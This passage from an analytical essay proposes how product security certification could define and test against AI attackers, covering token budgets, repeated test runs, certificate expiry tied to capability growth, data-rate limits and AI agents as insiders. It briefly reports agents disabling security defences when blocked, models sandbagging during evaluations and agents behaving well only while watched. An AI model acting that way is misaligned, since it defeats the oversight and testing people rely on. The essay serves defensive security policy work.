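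That combined effect is hard to express in the smartcard score, which has no row for repeating the attack on a million devices. O'Donoghue points out that many connected devices each have their own key, so losing one isn't a catastrophe, but an attack that spreads to the rest would be catastrophic.

Revising the rules is also slow. The current smartcard rules became binding more than nine months after the European group of certification authorities endorsed them. Agents that came only about eight months after the chatbots RAND's participants used solved the same challenges in under an hour. Eurosmart wants ENISA to update schemes through technical specifications, which would be quicker than amending the regulation each time. Faster updates would help with known attacks if someone also reassesses the certificates already in use.

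No revision can assign points to an attack that no laboratory has thought of. This problem is older than AI, since a human researcher found EUCLEAK after 14 years of evaluations had missed it. AI may make it worse by letting more people search for such flaws.

Defenders of the scale can answer that laboratories have AI as well. CERT-EU has built and tested its own AI system to try to break into networks, and an evaluator who gives an agent the source code should have an advantage over an outsider who has only the finished product. This is probably the best argument for the existing scheme, and using AI may well improve evaluations. But the advantage ends with the evaluation, because a laboratory that finished in January 2026 could use only the models available then, while attackers can try every later model on the same product for as long as customers use it.

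## Writing a certification level for AI attackers

No standards body has published a certification level that specifies an AI attacker. ISO/IEC's planned table of attack potential for deep learning mainly covers attacks on image recognition, such as the vision of a self-driving car. The table was still a working draft in March 2026, according to the *Liaison Statement* (2026) from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the working group that maintains the international text of the Common Criteria.

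Researchers and government institutes have proposed parts of a certification level for AI attackers, including who should carry out the attacks and with what permissions. Nobody appears to have combined these parts, so anyone who drafts a whole level has to infer what is missing.

### Choosing a unit of strength

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, is one of the few attempts to give a security level a pass mark. It redefines each RAND level as a 95% probability of resisting an attempt to steal a model's weights in under two months. A test could target both the probability and the deadline. But the attackers are still RAND's teams of people, so a level for AI attackers needs to measure attackers in another unit.

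A certification level could define the attacker by naming an AI model, which every laboratory can run and buyers can look up, but the name alone leaves much of the attacker unspecified. The AI Security Institute (AISI), working with the security company Irregular, found that since November 2025 the leading models can make productive use of budgets of *tokens* (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) 10 to 50 times larger than before. The same model can therefore be a weak or a strong attacker, depending on how many tokens a laboratory lets it use. Its developer may also retire it, and then nobody can repeat the test.

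An AI attacker's computing budget affects how far it gets. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with computing, so each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same amount of progress. AISI saw no plateau, so there is no obvious budget beyond which a tester can assume that more computing would not help. GlobalPlatform already wants to tie the effort of a software assessment to the assurance level, because evaluators have too much code to analyse in the time they have. A token budget could be one measure of that effort.

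Buyers can understand an attacker's budget more easily in dollars than in tokens, and RAND already uses dollars. But a budget that once described a weak attacker may now buy a strong one. The agents that solved all of RAND's practice challenges cost less than $20, while RAND's weakest class of attacker has up to $1,000. A level that states the budget in dollars therefore also has to give a date and a price list.

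The number of parallel agents also matters, but a thousand agents are less effective than a thousand independent attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. The warning is about agents that approve each other's work, but copies of one model searching for flaws would probably overlook the same things too.

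Elapsed time is useful mainly where the product imposes a wait or where defenders will eventually notice the attack, because in other cases an attacker can shorten it by using more agents.

Access goes out of date more slowly than any of these, because source code, a stolen password or a key to the building will mean much the same in five years, whatever models exist by then. Gekker and colleagues note that an agent can run thousands of probes without tiring but can't plug in a USB stick or follow somebody through a secure door unless a person helps.

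That makes human help part of the attacker's strength. A certification level can specify how many hours a human assistant works and what training they have, but one good hint from an expert may help more than a hundred hours of routine work.

No single unit is enough to define the level. If the level named only the model, for example, a developer could choose the strongest one but give it only an hour. The level would have to specify the model and its tools, the budget, the number of agents, the time, the access and the human help together. This combination could be called the *reference attacker*. Both the term and the combination are inferences, and neither is part of any published standard.

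### Running the test

Commercial laboratories have experience and accreditation, but they may not get the strongest models. Government institutes are better placed to get them, and AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models with their developers' cooperation. An institute could maintain the reference attacker and lend it to laboratories under supervision, much as a standards office lends out calibrated weights, though it is also an inference that this would work.

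Published proposals for the top of the scale go further and put government agencies in charge of the attacks. Nevo wants the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA to lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against important AI systems, using previously unknown flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' passwords. Gekker and colleagues also favour government-led attacks, because agencies can draw on intelligence about real adversaries. Their paper discloses that three of its twelve contributors work for Irregular, which sells this kind of testing, though using government testers would not obviously favour the company.

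An intelligence agency has conflicts of interest too. If it finds a flaw in a widely used product, it may prefer to keep it secret for use in its own operations, and foreign buyers would have good reason to wonder whether it had done so. Agencies therefore seem better suited to testing their own country's AI companies than to certifying products for export.

AISI has tried a modest version of such a test on its own research platform. Over two weeks, staff used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy. They found and fixed several problems, including a previously unknown misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A staging copy is a sensible target for certification too, since agents can attack it without harming customers.

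The reference model should not refuse to attack. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and in a certification test each refusal would look like resistance by the product. But a capable model without safeguards is itself dangerous. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which agents given harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities and disabled security defences when something blocked them. An agent told to attack needs at least an isolated network, complete logs and a person who can switch it off.

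When an attack succeeds, Gekker and colleagues suggest allowing two weeks for urgent repairs and four for high-priority ones. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the product was strong or that the attacker was weak.

The best check is to give the same set-up a copy of the product that contains known flaws. If it misses most of them, its failure against the real product is only weak evidence that the product is secure. Artificial flaws may be too easy to find, so evaluators should prefer real ones from earlier versions. They should use only flaws that became public after the model's training, since the model might remember older ones. Irregular keeps its test scenarios private for a similar reason. Its *CyScenarioBench* measures whether models can carry out a long attack in a network they have never seen, with simulated employees they can try to trick.

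The logs also help. Irregular records how attacks fail, for instance because the model lost track of what it had done or kept following a dead end. If most failures are of this kind, the product has hardly been tested. The evidence for the product's security is much stronger if the model reaches the same barrier in every run, identifies it correctly and still can't get past it.

Evaluators should also repeat the attack with budgets of, say, one, ten and a hundred units. If the agents get further each time, the largest budget was probably too small. The model may also have been *sandbagging*, or hiding its abilities during the test. AISI has experimented with ways to detect this, but a certificate would be weak if it depended on one model not sandbagging.

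Agents may take a different route on every attempt, which is awkward for a scheme that values repeatable results. The abstract of ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026) raises reproducibility as a concern about laboratories' AI tools in general. For a reference attacker, the answer is to run the attack many times. If each run has a probability *p* of success, the probability that *n* independent runs all fail is:

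(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that *p* is no more than 5%, evaluators need 59 runs with no successes, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a limit of 1%, they need 299. These figures apply only to the set-up the evaluators used. If every run overlooks the same kind of attack, the results are no evidence about an attacker who would try it.

### When the certificate should expire

An EUCC certificate normally lasts up to five years. The *time horizon* is the usual measure for comparing that period with the growth of AI ability. It is the number of hours a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability.

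AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimated doubling time for the horizon of cyber tasks of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the 4.7-month figure is for 80% reliability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate from the research firm Lyptus of 5.7 months since 2024.

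**Expiry calculation.** If the trend continues, the growth over the life of a certificate is:

growth = 2^(months of validity ÷ doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 5.9 times | About 7,000 times |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, in The Decoder) | 4.3 times | About 1,500 times |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 2.8 times | About 180 times |

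Lyptus found that two models from early 2026 could complete three-hour tasks with a 50% success rate. At the growth rate it reports, models in 2031 would manage tasks of 4,400 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

The five-year column is too uncertain to use as a forecast, because the data cover less than two years of fast growth and come from practice tasks rather than certified products. A horizon 1,500 times longer also doesn't make a product 1,500 times easier to break. On the other hand, AISI reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both of its trends. The one-year column is enough to justify a shorter certificate. Even at the slowest rate, an attacker at the end of the first year can handle tasks almost three times as long as the attacker in the laboratory's test could.

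The same formula can set an expiry date. Suppose the laboratory tests with a restricted model whose horizon is four times that of the best model on general sale, but the certificate claims resistance only to models on general sale. Those models need two doublings to catch up:

months of validity = doubling time × log₂(margin)

A fourfold margin lasts 9.4 months at AISI's faster rate and 16 months at its slower one. A certificate would need a margin of about 7,000-fold to last five years at the faster rate. No laboratory has a model that far ahead of the market.

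A date is only a guess about when the attacker will have changed, so certain events should also trigger a retest:

- a model on general sale reaches the horizon of the tested model
- the tested model itself leaks, or its developer starts selling it
- somebody releases agent software that gets much more out of existing models
- researchers publish an attack on the product or on a component it shares with others
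- the customer gives its own AI agents new permissions in the product

The EUCC's procedure for reassessing a certificate when the threat changes could probably accommodate this list, but the list is an inference. Gekker and colleagues suggest going beyond separate tests to continuous checking, modeled on the American nuclear regulator, which stations at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor. For products, a cheaper equivalent would be to let AI agents attack a reference copy all year round.

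### Attackers that nobody can imitate

According to Gekker and colleagues, no commercial service can fully simulate an OC5 operation. To compensate, they suggest giving the testers an insider's password, the kind of network access that an unknown flaw would provide, and full knowledge of the system. This is a reasonable way to extend a test, because it assumes that the stronger attacker has already succeeded in the early stages. The test still shows only what these testers could do from that point.

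To cover a stronger attacker, a certificate needs claims that don't depend on the tester. These claims can rest on a physical limit or a mathematical proof.

| Basis of the claim | Evidence | What still has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks | Capable attackers tried and did not succeed | Real attackers are no stronger than the testers and have no better ideas |
| Physical limit | Some quantity, such as data per second, cannot exceed a fixed value | The hardware enforces the limit, and there is no way around it |
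| Proof | A theorem about the design | The real product matches the design, and the theorem is about the right property |

The limit on outgoing data in the draft standard for RAND SL5 is a good example of a physical limit. Thiergart and colleagues intend it to prevent the theft of model weights "even if attempts go undetected". To meet Dean's two-month deadline for a two-terabyte model, the limit has to be below about 386 kilobytes a second. At the ten kilobytes a second in the earlier invented example, copying the model would take more than six years.

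The calculation rests on several assumptions, one of which Thiergart and colleagues state: the model has to be much larger than the outputs people need from it. If researchers need terabytes of results every week, the limit has to rise, which weakens the protection. The draft suggests some ways to reduce the amount of data sent out, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

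The six-year figure also depends on the thief needing the whole file. If a version compressed to a quarter of the size is good enough, copying it would take about a year and a half. A thief might instead use *distillation*, which means training a second model on the first model's answers without copying the weights. Gekker and colleagues warn that this remains possible even if special hardware keeps the weights from leaving. The answers would pass through the limited connection as legitimate traffic.

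An asset's size matters most when the asset is a secret rather than a model. Dean estimates that a thief would need two terabytes for the weights but only about one kilobyte for a month's most important research insights. He calls this a difference of about a million times, but his figures give two billion. Over a connection so slow that stealing the weights would take six years, stealing the kilobyte would take a tenth of a second.

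Lastly, the device that enforces the limit has to be secure, since an attacker could open it or tamper with it at the factory. Gekker and colleagues note that FIPS 140-3 was a starting point for tamper resistance but was not explicitly designed to address attacks by states. They cite estimates that hardware able to withstand such attacks would take 18 months to four years to develop.

Proofs have similar gaps. RAND's proposed data centres for running trained models combine *data diodes*, which let data flow in only one direction, with formally verified rules for communication between separate parts of the system. Gekker and colleagues propose proving that a given computer or AI agent can't send out more than a set amount of data. They expect AI programming tools to make such proofs much cheaper. But a proof about network traffic doesn't cover an employee who memorises a page and walks out.

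A certificate should therefore list each assumption along with the strongest attacker it has been tested against. If the best evidence for the limiter's casing is a test against criminals, the six-year figure is safe to rely on against criminals who can reach the casing, but not against stronger attackers who can.

This approach could also be used to write a level above OC5, which no published scheme has. The level could be defined by which limits would still hold if every computer inside the boundary were already hostile, rather than by a description of the attacker. The draft's data limit might hold if its hardware were outside the attacker's reach. Measures that depend on detecting suspicious behaviour or keeping the staff loyal probably would not.

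### The AI system as an insider

Companies increasingly let AI agents write code and manage servers, so an attacker may already have an account on the company's systems. Gekker and colleagues describe these agents as combining the worst features of insiders and outsiders. They have wide access, as employees do, and can act on a scale that overwhelms the people monitoring them, as outside hackers can. An agent might attack the company because a criminal has manipulated it or because its own goals have gone wrong.

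An ordinary Common Criteria certificate can exclude an AI agent as an attacker without anyone noticing. If the security target assumes honest administrators and the customer lets an AI agent administer the system, the assumption covers the agent too, though nobody has tested whether it holds. ISO/IEC's working group is studying whether the concept of a target of evaluation fits AI systems and cloud services. In the meantime, a level for AI attackers should require the security target to list every AI agent with access, state its permissions, and treat it as a possible attacker.

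Evaluators would give those permissions to the reference attacker and tell it to break out. Testing the customer's own agent is less reliable because the agent may behave well only while it knows people are watching. The reference attacker can stand in for the agent as long as it is at least as capable.

This condition fails at a leading AI company. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating its own research, where the agent inside may be the newest model in the world and no outside tester would have anything stronger. For such a company, the claims about insiders have to rest mainly on physical limits and on restricting what the agent is given. The draft suggests, for example, that the most capable model could write only high-level plans inside the enclave, and weaker models outside would carry them out.

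Gekker and colleagues also recommend giving agents short-lived identities with permissions for one task, rather than all of their human user's permissions. They advise against relying on one agent to check another, for the same reason that copies make poor independent attackers.

### A specimen statement

The product in this specimen is an invented system that stores an AI model and answers questions with it. All numbers are illustrative.

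| Item | Text of the certificate | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Example Vault 3.1 in configuration C, holding one model of at least 2 terabytes | Common Criteria practice |
| Claimed attacker | AI agents that use a model on general sale with a cyber time horizon of up to 8 hours and spend up to 10,000 euros on the attack | Inference |
| Tested attacker | Model R (restricted), without refusals, horizon 8 hours; 200 agents for up to 14 days; 10,000 euros for each run | Inference, using measurements like those of AISI |
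| Access | Source code, a private copy, and the permissions of the customer's research agent | Gekker and colleagues |
| Human help | One trained operator who restarts failed programs and gives no hints | Inference |
| Result | No run in 60 copied or changed the weights; the same set-up exploited 17 of 20 known flaws in a control copy | Inference |
| Physical limit | Outgoing data cannot exceed 10 kilobytes a second; copying 2 terabytes takes more than six years if there is no other exit and the limiter is intact | Thiergart and colleagues |
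| Expiry | Nine months after the test, or when a model on general sale exceeds a horizon of 8 hours | Inference |
| Not claimed | Resistance to stronger models, larger budgets, skilled people working with AI, agents with administrator permissions, physical attack, bribery, distillation or the theft of small secrets | Inference |

The best model on general sale at the time of the test has a two-hour horizon, which gives the fourfold margin on which the nine months are based.

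Sixty failures and no successes support only the claim that a single run has at most about a 5% chance of succeeding, but a buyer could easily read them as near-certainty that an attack will fail. An attacker with a private copy can keep trying. If the chance were 5%, fifty independent runs would have a 92% chance of at least one success. They would cost 500,000 euros, which a criminal group in RAND's OC3 could afford. The certificate excludes this attacker by capping the budget at 10,000 euros, but a hurried buyer will probably overlook the cap.

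The physical limit could also mislead customers who keep passwords or research notes in the vault, because a thief could take those within seconds. A salesman will want to quote "more than six years", and these customers may conclude that nothing valuable can leave the vault before then.

### Objections to such a level

A level above the strongest available tester is empty for claims that rest on failed attacks, so the specimen limits those claims to less than the laboratory tested. A limit on data can still be meaningful at that level because it rests on arithmetic, as long as someone has examined its assumptions. People can examine many of these assumptions with ordinary tools, for example by checking whether a building has a second cable.

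A more practical complaint is that the reference model will be obsolete by the time the certificate is published. Gekker and colleagues see the same danger for any framework calibrated to today's systems. A margin and an expiry date help only if the paperwork is quick. OpenSSL waited about 19 months for its FIPS validation, which at AISI's faster rate is four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase. With a wait that long, a nine-month certificate would be worthless. The institute would have to publish results within weeks and put the test date on the front.

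Frequent tests are also expensive. Sixty runs at 10,000 euros each cost 600,000 euros, and retesting every nine months would mean seven tests in five years, or 4.2 million euros excluding salaries. Cheaper models would lower the cost, but for now a level like this makes sense only for products that protect something very valuable, or for a component that many products share.

Developers will also tune their products to the test. Gekker and colleagues worry that organisations will optimise for whatever auditors measure without materially improving their defences. Some tuning is useful, since a developer who runs the reference attacker themselves and fixes what it finds improves the product. Tuning is harmful when it exploits quirks of the model. For instance, a developer could fill the source code with comments that mislead Model R but wouldn't fool a person or a different model. Evaluators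 could guard against this by adding a second model and keeping its name secret until the test is over. The secrecy makes the result harder for others to repeat until the name is published.

The objection about false confidence is the hardest to answer. People read EAL4 as a mark out of seven, and they would surely read "AI Level 5" as proof against AI. Replacing numbered levels with a label that states the attacker, the budget and the expiry date would help. Buyers may still look only for the word "certified", as many did with Windows 2000. But without certification that covers AI attackers, they will go on relying on certificates that don't mention such attackers and so don't alert them to the issue.
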